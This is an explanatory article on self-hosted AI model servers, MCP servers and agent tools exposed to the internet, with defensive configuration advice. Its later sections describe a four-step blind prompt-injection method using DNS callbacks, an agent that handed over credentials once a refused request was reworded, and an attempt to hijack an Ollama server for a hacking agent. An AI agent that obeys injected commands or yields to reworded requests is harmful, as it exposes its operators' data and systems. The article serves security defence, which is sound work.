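# AI services exposed to the public internet: model servers, MCP servers, agent applications and web interfaces

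## What the services are and what it means for one to be exposed

An exposed AI service is a piece of AI software that accepts connections from any address on the public internet, whether or not it then asks for a password. Most such software is self-hosted, meaning that a company, university or hobbyist runs it on a machine they own or rent instead of using a product such as ChatGPT through its maker's website. It includes programs that load a language model and answer prompts, chat pages for using those programs, editors for building AI applications, and connectors that let an AI agent query a database or run a command. Owners usually intend these services for a handful of people, but strangers can reach many of them. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by the security research group SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, recorded about 175,000 machines running just one of these programs,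 Ollama, over 293 days.

Most of the tools are recent. The model-running programs llama.cpp, vLLM and Ollama appeared in 2023, as did the application builders Flowise and Langflow. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024).

People who host their own models mostly want privacy, lower costs or control. Prompts and documents can stay on the owner's hardware, and Open WebUI, a popular chat page, is designed to work entirely offline. Requestly, a vendor of developer tools, points out that Ollama has no usage fees, so the owner pays only for computing. That can still be expensive, since a rented graphics processor costs the same whether or not anyone is using it. Control means that the owner can choose and modify the model, and no provider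 can withdraw it. SentinelLABS, whose study is mostly a warning, grants that openly released models allow a flexibility that hosted platforms cannot match. It also notes that self-hosters give up the provider's central monitoring, access controls and abuse prevention. Owners who want these protections have to add them, and their data stays private only while outsiders cannot reach the machine.

### Addresses, ports, APIs and authentication

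An IP address is the number other computers use to reach a machine over a network. Any computer on the internet can send traffic to a public address, but a private address works only inside one network. For example, a home router might give a laptop the address 192.168.1.20, which computers outside the home network can't use to reach it. IPv4 addresses, the older and still common kind, are 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion of them, few enough to try them all. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a scanner that can survey the entire range in under an hour on a fast connection. Strangers can therefore find a service at a public IPv4 address even if nobody has linked to it or advertised it.

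A port is a number, up to 65,535, that identifies which program on a machine a connection is for. Websites usually use port 443, and Ollama uses 11434 by default. Some programs accept connections only from the machine they run on (called localhost, with the address 127.0.0.1), but changing one setting or using a relay service is enough to make them public.

The connection usually carries a request to an API, or application programming interface, the fixed set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. Ollama's API listens on localhost, port 11434, by default. A client sends it the name of a model and a prompt, and Ollama returns the text that the model generates. But the API of a typical AI program does much more than pass on prompts. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 158 endpoints, each a separate kind of request,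 from the documentation of 15 frameworks. Only 23 generated text or chat. Another 28 loaded, listed, inspected or deleted models, 19 handled files, and 16 managed Jupyter, a notebook program in which users run code.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before granting access. People typically prove who they are with a password. Programs use an API key, a long secret string sent with each request. Authorization comes afterwards and, according to IEEE's *Authentication*, determines what the identified party may do.

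Ollama's local API does not check for a key, as its documentation states. This is reasonable for a program that only its own machine can reach, but code that uses the API can mislead a programmer into thinking a key protects the server. OpenAI's client library, which many people use to talk to Ollama, requires a key, so a University of Virginia course guide supplies a dummy one, with a comment that Ollama does not use it.

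### The parts of a self-hosted system

Pellow Freight is a fictional customs broker with 22 employees, one of them a developer. It runs a complete AI system on two rented cloud machines and the developer's laptop. The cloud machines have public addresses, and a private network also connects them to each other.

| Where it runs | Program | What it holds or controls | Who needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
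| Cloud machine A | Ollama (model server) | Two open models and a graphics processor | Cloud machine B |
| Cloud machine A | Vector database | The text of six years of customs files | Cloud machine B |
| Cloud machine B | Open WebUI (browser interface) | Staff accounts and conversations | Staff |
| Cloud machine B | Flowise (workflow builder) | Prompts, workflows and saved credentials | Customers for the chat box, the developer for the editor |
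| Cloud machine B | LiteLLM (model gateway) | Keys to the firm's OpenAI and Anthropic accounts | Open WebUI and Flowise |
| Cloud machine B | MCP server | Access to the shipment database | Flowise |
| Laptop | A second Ollama, a demo page, a local MCP server | Test models and the developer's files | The developer |

A model server loads a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, into memory and uses them to turn each prompt into a reply. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up about 4 gigabytes, so a good laptop can run one. 4-bit formats made up 72% of the formats that SentinelLABS observed. Hou and colleagues divide this layer into inference engines, such as vLLM and llama.cpp, and serving frameworks, such as Ollama. The two categories overlap, because vLLM and llama.cpp also answer requests over a network.

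A browser interface gives users a chat page for the model server. Open WebUI stores user accounts and past conversations, and passes each prompt to Ollama or any other server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The demo page on the laptop uses Gradio, a toolkit that turns a short Python script into a web page colleagues can try.

A developer uses a workflow builder to assemble an AI application by connecting boxes on a screen. There are separate boxes for the prompt, the model, searching documents and calling outside systems. The finished workflow runs each time a user sends a message. Pellow's developer used Flowise to build the chat box on the firm's website. The workflow needs credentials for every system it connects to, and Flowise stores them. Other teams write the same kind of application in code, often with a library such as LangChain.

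LiteLLM is a model gateway that gives programs a single way to call more than 100 models from many providers, according to its *Getting Started* page. Pellow enters its real provider keys once, in the gateway. Each team then gets a virtual key, which the gateway can use to track spending and enforce a budget, as Real Python's *LiteLLM* entry describes. Prompts containing customer data go to Pellow's own Ollama, and routine drafting goes to a hosted model.

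An MCP server gives an AI agent tools to use. The Model Context Protocol site lists databases, local files, search engines and calculators among the things the protocol can connect. The server supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. The model picks a tool, the application around it sends the call, and the server carries it out. Padilla distinguishes local servers from remote ones. A local server starts as a helper process of the AI application and exchanges messages with it directly, so nobody can reach it over a network. A remote server is a web service. The platforms where developers commonly host one assign it a public address without requiring a login, so anyone can use the server unless its developer has added an access check.

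The vector database lets the system search documents by meaning. A special model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. To answer a question, the system embeds the question too and looks for the closest embeddings in the database. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*, which is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). The highest-scoring passages go into the prompt along with the question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Because the model takes text as input, the database usually stores the original text beside each embedding. Pellow's database therefore contains a readable copy of its customs files.

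Suppose a customer asks in the chat box whether a pallet of tiles has cleared customs in Oslo and what the duty was. Flowise fetches the relevant passages from the vector database and sends them with the question, through LiteLLM, to Ollama. The model replies with a request to look up the shipment. Flowise passes the request to the MCP server, which queries the database, and a second call to the model turns the result into a sentence. The customer has connected to one program, which has used four others to answer the question.

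### Reachable, open, usable and exploitable

Reports about exposed AI services often merge four separate facts: strangers can reach the service, it answers requests without a password, strangers could use it for real work, and it has a software flaw they could exploit. A reachable service can have any one of the last three properties without the other two.

Reachability is the easiest kind of exposure to measure and the least informative, because an open port may have nothing of interest behind it, or only a login page. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a survey of routers and similar devices at the edges of networks, counted a model server only when the replies identified both the software and a model, and it confirmed a single Ollama instance. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, reports a survey by Intruder, a firm that sells exposure monitoring, of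 machines whose names suggested AI software. It found more than 12,000 reachable copies of Open WebUI, of which 24 lacked authentication, and more than 2,650 of Flowise, of which 92 did. Open WebUI's defaults probably explain much of its low share. According to a guide from the hosting company CubePath, the first person to register becomes the administrator and must approve later users before they can use the page.

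A missing password can be deliberate. Marr found many chatbots that their owners had plainly built for customer support, with sound restrictions. A password may also cover only part of a service. vLLM's *Security* page warns that its API key protects some groups of requests and leaves others open, including one that runs the same model as the protected requests and another that pauses the server. A scan that tried only a protected request would record such a server as locked.

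Whether a stranger could do real work with a service depends on what the service is for. A model server is useful only if its model loads and replies at a tolerable speed. Marr sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% replied. Marr treats this as the share without authentication, but it may better reflect how many were working, because Ollama's local API has no built-in authentication and these servers had already answered a request for their list of models. Some of the servers that didn't reply may have been behind a proxy that protected only part of the API, while others may have had too little memory for the model. Similarly, SentinelLABS found that machines on home and telecom networks held more models on average than the others but were less often running one. About 5,000 of its 175,000 hosts combined high capability with steady availability,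 and these were online 87% of the time on average.

A workflow builder is useful because of the systems it connects to. One open Flowise instance that Marr examined listed many saved credentials but hid their values. A visitor could not have copied the keys but might have been able to use them through the chatbot's tools.

When a stranger deletes a model from an open Ollama server that has no password, the software is working as designed, and no update will prevent it. A software flaw, by contrast, lets someone do what the software should forbid, and it can undermine a login. Rapid7 lists one in versions of Open WebUI before 0.9.0 that affects sign-in through a company directory or an outside account. The software checked whether a first user already existed and only later assigned the administrator role, so two people who signed in to a new installation at nearly the same moment could both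 become administrators. The timing makes the attack hard, but the flaw still has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. A service can also become vulnerable to new attacks while its owner changes nothing. Over 90% of the instances of one AI tool that Marr sampled had serious known flaws. A week later, researchers had found a new flaw that let attackers run commands, and every instance was vulnerable to it.

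NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Every reachable service is therefore part of the attack surface, even one with a good password and no known flaw. The other three conditions determine how far an attempt is likely to get. The *Internet Exposure Reduction Guidance* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, follows much the same order. It tells organisations to find out what outsiders can reach, cut off whatever doesn't need to be public, and then deal with passwords and updates for the rest.

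By that standard, the chat box is the only Pellow Freight program that the public needs. But Pellow's Flowise set-up serves the chat box and the workflow editor on the same port, so opening that port to customers also exposes the editor to everyone. If the editor has no password, a stranger can rewrite the workflow and use it to search the customs files or call the MCP server's tools. They can do this even though neither the vector database nor the MCP server accepts outside connections, and a scan of Pellow's addresses would show only one open port.

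## How a service meant for local use becomes public

Owners often expose a service when they try to use it from a second machine. At Pellow Freight, the programs on cloud machine B need to reach Ollama on machine A, which has the public address 203.0.113.20 and the private address 10.0.0.5. Ollama only needs to accept connections at the private address, but the quickest ways to let B connect also open the public one.

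### Changing the bind address

By default, requests to Ollama from another machine fail with a "connection refused" error. *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a tutorial from the hosting company centron, starts with this error. The usual fix is to set the environment variable `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0:11434` and restart Ollama. Ollama documents the steps for macOS, Linux and Windows.

The value 0.0.0.0 covers every IPv4 address the machine has, private or public. The change lets colleagues on the same network connect to an office laptop, and it lets anyone on the internet connect to machine A unless a firewall blocks the port. Home routers usually block incoming connections until the owner forwards a port, but many Ollama servers on home networks are public anyway. SentinelLABS found 56% of its hosts on fixed-access telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers. When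 it grouped the same hosts differently, telecom and residential networks accounted for 32%.

An outside scan rarely shows how a service became public. ComfyUI, a visual editor for generating images, is a partial exception because one of its status pages lists the options the owner started it with. Hou and colleagues could read this page on only 4.5% of the instances they sampled. Of those, 41% were running with `--listen 0.0.0.0`, which makes ComfyUI accept connections from other machines. The rest presumably became public in some other way, such as through a proxy.

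If no other machine needs the service, the owner can keep the default. But Pellow needs access from machine B, so the developer should set `OLLAMA_HOST` to `10.0.0.5:11434`. Machine B can then connect, while requests to the public address will fail because Ollama isn't listening there.

Some guides skip this option. Drupal's *How to set up a provider*, written for users of the Drupal website software, tells readers to open port 11434 in their firewall to connections from any sender and then serve Ollama on 0.0.0.0. Following these instructions may do little harm on a desktop behind a home router, but on a rented server it makes Ollama public.

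### Publishing a Docker port

Docker runs a program in a container, an isolated environment with its own private network address. Other machines can't reach a container until its owner publishes a port, which links a port on the host machine to one inside the container. Ollama's official Docker commands all include the option `-p 11434:11434`, which links port 11434 on the host to port 11434 in the container when the container starts. Because the option names no address, Docker publishes the port on all of the host's addresses. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that publishing ports is "insecure by default" for this reason.

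Suppose Pellow's developer has already protected machine A with ufw, the simple firewall tool that comes with Ubuntu and Debian, and allowed only port 22, for remote login. The developer then starts Ollama with the official command. Anyone on the internet can now use the model, but when the developer checks the firewall, it still lists only port 22.

The cause is the order in which Linux handles a packet, as Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains. When a stranger's request arrives at 203.0.113.20, port 11434, a rule that Docker has added replaces the destination with the container's private address. Linux then treats the packet as traffic to pass on, so it never checks it against the ufw rules that allow only port 22, which apply to traffic for machine A itself. Docker's rules let the packet through, and Ollama answers.

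The developer can prevent this by putting an address in front of the port numbers:

| Option in the Docker command | Who can connect | Effect at Pellow |
|---|---|---|
| `-p 11434:11434` | Anyone who can reach any of machine A's addresses | Machine B can use Ollama, and so can strangers |
| `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` | Programs on machine A | Strangers can't connect, but neither can machine B |
| `-p 10.0.0.5:11434:11434` | Machines on the private network | Machine B can use Ollama and strangers can't |

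The second form is right for anyone who runs Ollama and the programs that use it on one machine. For Pellow, it would stop the chat box from working, and a developer in a hurry might take that for a fault and go back to the first form. When the program that uses Ollama also runs in a container on the same machine, the owner needn't publish Ollama's port, because containers on a shared Docker network can reach each other directly.

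In Docker releases before 28.0.0, machines on the same local network segment could reach a port published to 127.0.0.1, so owners of older versions should update. An owner can also make 127.0.0.1 the default for every published port, but Docker has separate settings for its built-in network and for networks that users create. Docker Compose, a tool for starting several containers together, normally creates its own network, so changing only the built-in network's setting leaves those containers public. Neither setting affects Swarm, Docker's system for running services across several machines.

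### A cloud firewall rule that admits everyone

A cloud firewall runs in the hosting company's network, outside the rented machine, so it checks traffic before Docker can redirect it and can block port 11434 even where ufw fails. But customers can easily undo this protection with a rule that accepts connections from 0.0.0.0/0. In a firewall rule, that notation means any sender, whereas the bind address 0.0.0.0 refers to the machine's own addresses. A developer whose home IP address changes from week to week may well choose this setting to avoid editing the rule each time.

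On AWS, a new set of firewall rules blocks all incoming connections by default. The scanning company LeakIX still counted 1,686 open Ollama instances there, out of 12,269 worldwide (*12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, 2026). Someone had almost certainly opened the port on those machines. At some other hosts, a new server has no external firewall until the customer sets one up, so a careless bind address or Docker command is enough to expose the service.

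To close this route, Pellow can write a rule that accepts traffic on port 11434 only from machine B's private address. It also needs to check the IPv6 rules, where ::/0 means every sender. With the port restricted this way, Ollama stays private even if the developer later repeats the Docker mistake.

### A reverse proxy without a login

A reverse proxy is a web server that receives requests from outside and passes them to another program. Ollama gives an example configuration for nginx, a widely used reverse proxy. In the example, nginx listens on port 80, the standard port for unencrypted web traffic, and forwards every request to port 11434 on the same machine. Ollama still listens only on 127.0.0.1, so an owner who checks its bind address will see nothing wrong. Forwarded requests appear to Ollama to come from the local machine. The example also rewrites the host name in each request to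 `localhost:11434`, because Ollama rejects unfamiliar host names when it listens only locally.

The example doesn't include a login, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, a German guide to checking and securing Ollama servers. The guide recommends adding one, along with HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. Anyone who intercepts a plain HTTP connection can read a password sent over it. Hou and colleagues found plain HTTP on 129,811 of the 320,102 AI services in their 2025 survey, about 41%.

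*Local AI with Ollama*, a guide from ThingsBoard, which makes software for connected devices, shows a safer arrangement in which an nginx proxy and Ollama run in separate containers on a shared Docker network. Only nginx has a published port, so outsiders cannot connect to Ollama directly, and nginx requires a username and password. If the owner leaves Ollama's own port published, strangers can use it to bypass the password.

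### A tunnel

A tunnel can make a service public even when the machine has no public address and its firewall blocks every incoming connection. The owner runs a program, such as ngrok or Cloudflare's `cloudflared`, which opens an outgoing connection to a relay company. The company assigns a public web address and sends any request for that address back through the connection. Most firewalls permit outgoing connections, so the owner doesn't have to change any network settings. Ollama gives a one-line command for each program, and neither command adds a login. Gradio's share links use the same method.

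Pellow's developer might open a tunnel on the laptop to show a colleague a test model for ten minutes. Until the developer closes the tunnel, anyone with the address can use the model, and a scan of Pellow's own addresses won't find it. The simplest remedy is to close the tunnel after the demo. For longer use, the owner can require a login at the relay or connect the two machines through a VPN, a private encrypted network that only enrolled devices can join.

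Ollama can become public in so many ways that checking its settings is not a reliable way to tell whether it is exposed. Cornelißen suggests requesting the list of models at the machine's public address from a different network, such as a phone hotspot. If the server returns a valid list, even an empty one, it is open. No reply is less conclusive, since the service may still be reachable over IPv6, on another port, or through a proxy or tunnel.

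### Whether Ollama is public by default

Published sources disagree on whether Ollama is publicly exposed by default. Hou and colleagues wrote that it exposes its API publicly by default. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a report by the data-security company Cyera on a flaw that leaks the server's memory, also states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces, and SecurityWeek repeated the claim. But Ollama's documentation states that the program listens on 127.0.0.1 by default, and SentinelLABS describes this as the intended design.

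Two years before Cyera's report, *Probllama*, the security company Wiz's account of an earlier flaw, reported that the standard Linux installation listens only on localhost, while the official container listens on 0.0.0.0. The container has to do this because 127.0.0.1 inside a container means the container itself, so a program that listened only there would never receive requests from the host.

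Ollama's Docker container isn't public until someone publishes its port, but the official command for running it publishes the port, and Ollama's original announcement of the Docker image included the same option. Someone who copies the command onto a rented server with no outside firewall gets a public model server with no password, without changing any settings. The normal installer sets up a private server. Calling Ollama public by default is therefore wrong in general but fair for the official Docker instructions on an unprotected server.

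It isn't clear how many servers were exposed in each way. LeakIX says that most people run Ollama through Docker, but also that they set `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0 to reach it from another machine, and it doesn't measure either. Cyera cites 100 million downloads of the Docker image, which includes repeat and automated downloads. A server on port 11434 gives the same replies however its owner exposed it.

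### The defaults of the main products

Other AI programs differ in where they listen for connections and whether they require a password. The table shows how each one behaves when its owner starts it in the usual way and adds no security settings.

| Program | Where it accepts connections | Login |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, normal installation | This machine only, port 11434 | None, and no built-in option for one |
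| Ollama, official Docker command | Every address of the host, port 11434 | None, and no built-in option for one |
| llama.cpp server | This machine only, port 8080 | None unless the owner sets an API key |
| vLLM | Every address, port 8000 | None unless the owner sets an API key, which covers only part of the API |
| Open WebUI, standard Docker command | Every address of the host, port 3000 | User accounts, and the first person to register becomes administrator |
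| LiteLLM gateway | Every address, port 4000 | None unless the owner sets a master key |
| ComfyUI | This machine only, port 8188 | None |
| Gradio | This machine only, port 7860 | None unless the developer adds one |
| Jupyter | This machine only, port 8888 | A random token, created at start-up |

Flowise and Langflow have changed how sign-in works between versions, so an old installation may be open while a new one requires an account. MCP servers have no common default because the protocol makes authorization optional.

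According to Ollama's documentation, the `OLLAMA_API_KEY` variable holds the key for reaching the company's own hosted models at ollama.com. Setting it doesn't make an owner's server require a key, though it is easy to misread that way.

Hou and colleagues sent requests without credentials to samples of public services to gauge the effect of default settings. About 80% of the Ollama servers answered, compared with 10% for llama.cpp, 2.8% for vLLM and 0.5% for Open WebUI. The researchers took a high rate as a sign of permissive defaults. That is plausible for Ollama, which has no login, and for Open WebUI, which requires one, but it doesn't explain the low rate for vLLM well, since vLLM doesn't require a key either. The low rates probably overstate how many services had a password, because some of the failed requests produced "not found" errors, which are not evidence of one.

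### Who should fix it

Users have asked Ollama's maintainers for a built-in login since October 2023, according to LeakIX's review of the project's public discussions. The first person to ask how to protect the API with a key was told to use nginx as a proxy. In September 2024, a contributor offered working code for a username and password, but Ollama's founder turned it down and again recommended a proxy. Another collaborator wrote in January 2025 that "ollama is an LLM inference engine" and that external projects add other functions. Several more contributions stalled or were rejected the following month.

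The maintainers have a reasonable case, because their installer already keeps the service private and the people who open it to a network need different kinds of login. A company may want its staff directory to control access, while a hobbyist wants one password. Proxies such as nginx already handle both and have had years of testing. The maintainers are not careless about security in general, and committed a fix about four hours after Wiz reported its flaw on 5 May 2024.

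LeakIX replies that proxies work but that most people never set one up. It describes the typical user as a developer or hobbyist who follows the quick-start instructions, opens the service to reach it from another machine and moves on. It also argues that a login would limit the damage from flaws nobody has found yet. A password can stop most strangers from reaching a flaw, even though the flaw is still there.

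Leaving the login to a proxy also causes trouble for people who set one up. In *AI Chat Ollama API Key*, a support thread from the programming-tool maker JetBrains, a customer whose Ollama server required a key found nowhere to enter it in the company's AI assistant. The reply suggested adding another proxy to translate between the two. In *Add support for headers in the Ollama model node*, Loan_J described a similar problem with the workflow builder n8n. With the password written into the server's address, n8n could list the models but failed when the workflow ran. If Ollama had its own key, developers of programs that connect to it would have a single method to support.

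LeakIX proposes an environment variable to hold a key and about 20 lines of code to check it. *Implement optional API Key Authentication for Secure Server-Client Communication* (ShadovvBeast, 2023) added a similar check to llama.cpp in December 2023. But an optional key wouldn't protect LeakIX's typical user, who doesn't add security settings. To protect them, Ollama would have to refuse connections from other machines until the owner either set a key or explicitly chose to run without one. A smaller step is to change the port option in the official Docker command to `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`. This needs no new code, and people who want remote access could still choose another address.

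Docker users have had much the same dispute. *the dangers of ufw docker* (2014) describes a MongoDB database in a container that accepted outside connections although ufw allowed only remote login. In a later GitHub discussion, one participant wanted prominent warnings, and another wanted Docker to work with ufw's rules. Docker now documents the problem but still publishes container ports to every address by default. It advises most users against turning off its firewall rules because that is likely to break the containers' networking.

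LeakIX cites three databases as precedents for changing a default. Redis accepted connections on every address without a password until 2016, when version 3.2 added a protected mode that refuses outside connections unless the owner configures them. Attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases in January 2017 and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB later changed its defaults. Elasticsearch turned its security features on by default in version 8.0. Popular projects can therefore make the change, but LeakIX gives no counts from before and after, so these cases don't establish how much exposure fell. A fair test would compare old and new versions of the same program in the same scan, because existing installations often keep their old settings after the default changes.

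Ollama's installer uses a private bind address by default, yet a great many Ollama servers are public, partly because anyone who wants remote access has to override that default. A required login would stay in place after the owner opened the port. Open WebUI requires a login, and the Intruder survey found very few reachable copies without one. The two programs have different users and purposes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a required login protects people who need remote access better than a private bind address does.

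## How exposed AI services differ from ordinary websites

An AI service usually lets a stranger's request do more than an online shop does, and the risk depends on how much the request can do. A public port is not a problem in itself, since online shops accept connections from strangers all day.

### One request to each

Suppose a customer looks up a floor tile on a shop's website. Now suppose Pellow Freight's developer accidentally makes the company's Ollama server public by running the official Docker command, and a stranger finds the server and sends it a question.

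| Step | Shop website | Pellow's Ollama |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | The browser connects to port 443 | The stranger's program connects to port 11434 |
| See what is there | The customer reads the pages that the owner has published | The stranger requests the list of models and gets their names and sizes |
| Send a request | The customer picks a product, and the browser sends its number | The stranger sends the name of a model and any text at all |
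| Process it | The server looks up a database record and fills in a page, in a few thousandths of a second | The graphics processor runs the model for several seconds |
| Reply | The page that every other customer gets | Newly generated text |
| Ask for a change | The server asks for the owner's password | Ollama deletes the model or downloads another |

An online shop's owner may well use port 443 to change prices and remove products, but those pages require a login. Ollama uses one port for both questions and management, and has no login for either. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports 290,887 requests over 84 days to four honeypots, decoys that imitated an Ollama server without running a model. Of these, 56,063 asked the model to process some text, and 3,983 tried to download, create, upload or delete models. An ordinary firewall rule can't separate the two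 kinds of request, because it either opens port 11434 to a sender or closes it. A proxy can separate them if the server's owner lists the requests it should pass on.

Visitors to an ordinary website see what its owner chose to publish and have to guess at the rest. Ollama gives any caller its version, its models and their details, and 79% of the requests to the honeypots asked for this sort of information. MCP servers also list their tools. An ordinary API can publish a similar description, as Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* notes, but in MCP it is part of the protocol. One program can therefore query every MCP server it finds, whereas an attacker usually has to study each company's API separately.

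### What a stolen request costs

An online shop can ignore most unwanted visits because serving a page costs almost nothing. If it rents a server for 10 cents an hour and the server can deliver 100 pages a second, each page costs about 0.00003 cents.

Suppose Pellow's machine A has an H100, a common Nvidia data-centre processor. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, might take 10 seconds. If the processor is running nothing else, the answer uses 0.82 cents of its time, nearly 30,000 times the cost of the page.

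The gap is smaller on a busy server, because the processor can work on many requests at once. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper from a company that publishes GPU prices, estimates that an H100 running one large open model costs 64 cents per million output tokens, or 27 cents at full use. At 64 cents, the 1,000-token answer costs 0.064 cents, still about 2,300 times as much as the page.

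The four honeypots received 56,063 requests over 84 days, or about 167 a day each, which is a plausible rate of stolen requests. Most were trivial, such as simple arithmetic or instructions to repeat a word, and were probably sent to check that a model was working. Elzer and colleagues timed similar prompts on Ollama at roughly 2 to 3 seconds each. The table's figures are based on assumed times of 3 seconds for a short prompt and 10 seconds for anything longer, with one request running at a time.

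| Stolen use | Requests a day | Processor time a day | Value at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot rate, short prompts | 167 | 8 minutes | $0.41 |
| Honeypot rate, longer answers | 167 | 28 minutes | $1.37 |
| One agent job of 2,000 steps | 2,000 | 5 hours 33 minutes | $16.39 |
| Constant use | 8,640 | 24 hours | $70.80 |

The agent job is based on a real attempt. On 20 March 2026, Zenity Labs caught a stranger trying to use a decoy Ollama server as the model for Strix, an automated hacking agent. The prompt was 140,000 characters long and required the agent to take at least 2,000 steps. Each step is a new request that repeats the conversation so far, so 10 seconds may be too low.

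Rental prices depend on how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October. Using that price would raise the values in the table by about 20%. The number of requests is much less certain. A working server would probably attract heavier use than a decoy with canned replies, but serious attempts may be rarer than 167 a day. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another decoy that recorded 175 active attempts to hijack its model in its final week, an average of 25 a day.

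At these rates, the stolen computing is worth little. Pellow's bill wouldn't change, because it pays a flat $70.80 a day in rent. But customers may have to wait while the processor handles a stranger's prompts. The delay can be much longer if the stranger requests a model that isn't in memory. Elzer and colleagues found that switching models in Ollama added 52 to 54 seconds. If all 167 short prompts forced a switch, they would take up the machine for about 2.6 hours a day.

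The bill does grow if the service automatically rents more machines when it is busy or forwards requests to a paid model. Sysdig, a cloud security company, estimated that strangers using a paid model account could, in the worst case, cost the victim $46,000 a day. That is about 650 times the daily rent of an H100, so an open gateway to paid models is a much greater financial risk than an open model server.

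### When text leads to action

In a well-built online shop, the server treats what a customer types into the search box as a search term. An AI agent passes the text to a model, which may choose a tool in response, so the visitor's wording influences what the software does. Ollama by itself only returns text, so this risk comes from the applications around it, such as Pellow's Flowise chat box, which can call the MCP server.

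If the tools have no access check of their own, only the model's refusal can keep a stranger from getting the data, and models do not refuse reliably. An exposed agent that Wiz tested refused a blunt request for cloud credentials but returned them when the researchers described the same action as a routine check.

Some AI services also run code on purpose, whereas a stranger who can run commands on an ordinary website's server has found a serious flaw. Kestra, a program for automating workflows, runs commands because its users need it to. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a Kestra server where the attackers had probably used a flaw to bypass the login, which they wouldn't have needed to do on a server with no login. Once inside, they could create a workflow containing a shell script, and Kestra ran it as it would any user's.

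An AI service may hold many more keys than an online shop's server, which typically has a few for its database and payment processor. A model gateway such as Pellow's LiteLLM stores the keys to every provider account the firm uses.

### Blind prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The obvious way to check whether it worked is to read the reply, but an agent can run a command in the background and then answer as usual. In Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a report on attacks against its honeypots, the company describes a way around this that it calls blind prompt injection. It works in four steps:

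1. The attacker sets up a server that records every lookup of names under a certain domain, and makes up a different name for each target, such as k7f2.example.com.
2. The attacker sends the agent text that tells it to run a command contacting that name.
3. If the agent runs the command, the target machine needs the name's IP address. It sends a query to DNS, the internet's directory of names.
4. The query reaches the attacker's server, and the unique name identifies the target.

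The attacker now knows that the agent can run commands and will do so when a stranger tells it to, and can follow up with a more harmful instruction. DNS suits this purpose because many networks that block outgoing web connections still allow name lookups. If no query arrives, the attacker learns much less, because the model may have refused, the agent may have no tool for running commands, or the network may have blocked the lookup.

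Wiz saw signs of these attacks on LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, another workflow program. It didn't capture the prompts, but inferred them from the commands that ran on its honeypots and from published injection techniques. Node-RED users can put a command directly into a workflow without involving a model, so some of the commands may have run that way.

This method delivers the command in a new way, but security testers have long used outside callbacks to find flaws in ordinary web software when they can't see the output. Attackers also use callbacks against AI services without any prompt. For example, Elzer and colleagues recorded requests for Ollama to download models from callback addresses.

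The callback can also alert an owner who logs outgoing connections, even if the conversation looks normal. In another case that Microsoft investigated, a server running RAGFlow, a document search program, contacted a callback service several days before attackers ran code on it.

### Why filters and scanners miss valid requests

A web application firewall checks incoming requests for patterns common in attacks, such as pieces of database code in a search box. A vulnerability scanner looks for software with known flaws, often by comparing version numbers and replies to test requests with a catalogue. Both suit an online shop, where an attacker usually has to send something that no customer would.

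A stranger who uses Pellow's Ollama can send the same requests as Pellow. The honeypots received 3,832 requests to download a model. Of these, 1,512 gave the name of a real model and 2,232 gave made-up names that looked like tests. Only 82 contained a file path or web address instead of a name, which a filter could recognise as suspicious. A filter can still stop older kinds of attack on an AI service, but a request for a popular model contains nothing suspicious for it to block. The request may also bypass the filter, because a filter that protects a company's website on port 443 doesn't check traffic to port 11434.

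Wiz describes the same difficulty with MCP servers. When a stranger calls the server, it sends the database its usual kind of query, using its stored credentials. The database accepts the query as authorised, so there is no failed login to raise an alarm.

Filtering prompts helps only a little. A rule that blocked requests for "credentials" would have missed the wording that worked on the agent Wiz tested. Zenity Labs is more optimistic because an agent's instructions, tools and targets all appear in the requests it sends to the model. It recommends looking for very long prompts, large sets of tools and the names of known hacking agents. These checks could well have caught the Strix attempt, but ordinary coding agents also send long prompts with many tools, so an owner would first have to know what normal use looks like.

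Scanners have a similar gap. The CVE catalogue has an entry for Ollama's missing authentication, so a scanner that tests for it can report an open server. But the catalogue lists flaws in published software, so it can't cover an MCP server that Pellow's developer wrote. To find the problem there, someone has to check whether the server should accept requests from strangers at all.

### How much of this is new

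Most of these problems appeared years earlier in databases and notebooks. In early 2012, Roman Shtylman warned that the database program MongoDB accepted connections from other machines by default. According to SecurityWeek, the developers took more than two years to address the problem. In July 2015, *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a post by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, contrasted newer databases such as MongoDB with MySQL and PostgreSQL, which by default accepted only local connections and had some form of access control. About 30,000 MongoDB servers were then open, with nearly 600 terabytes of data.

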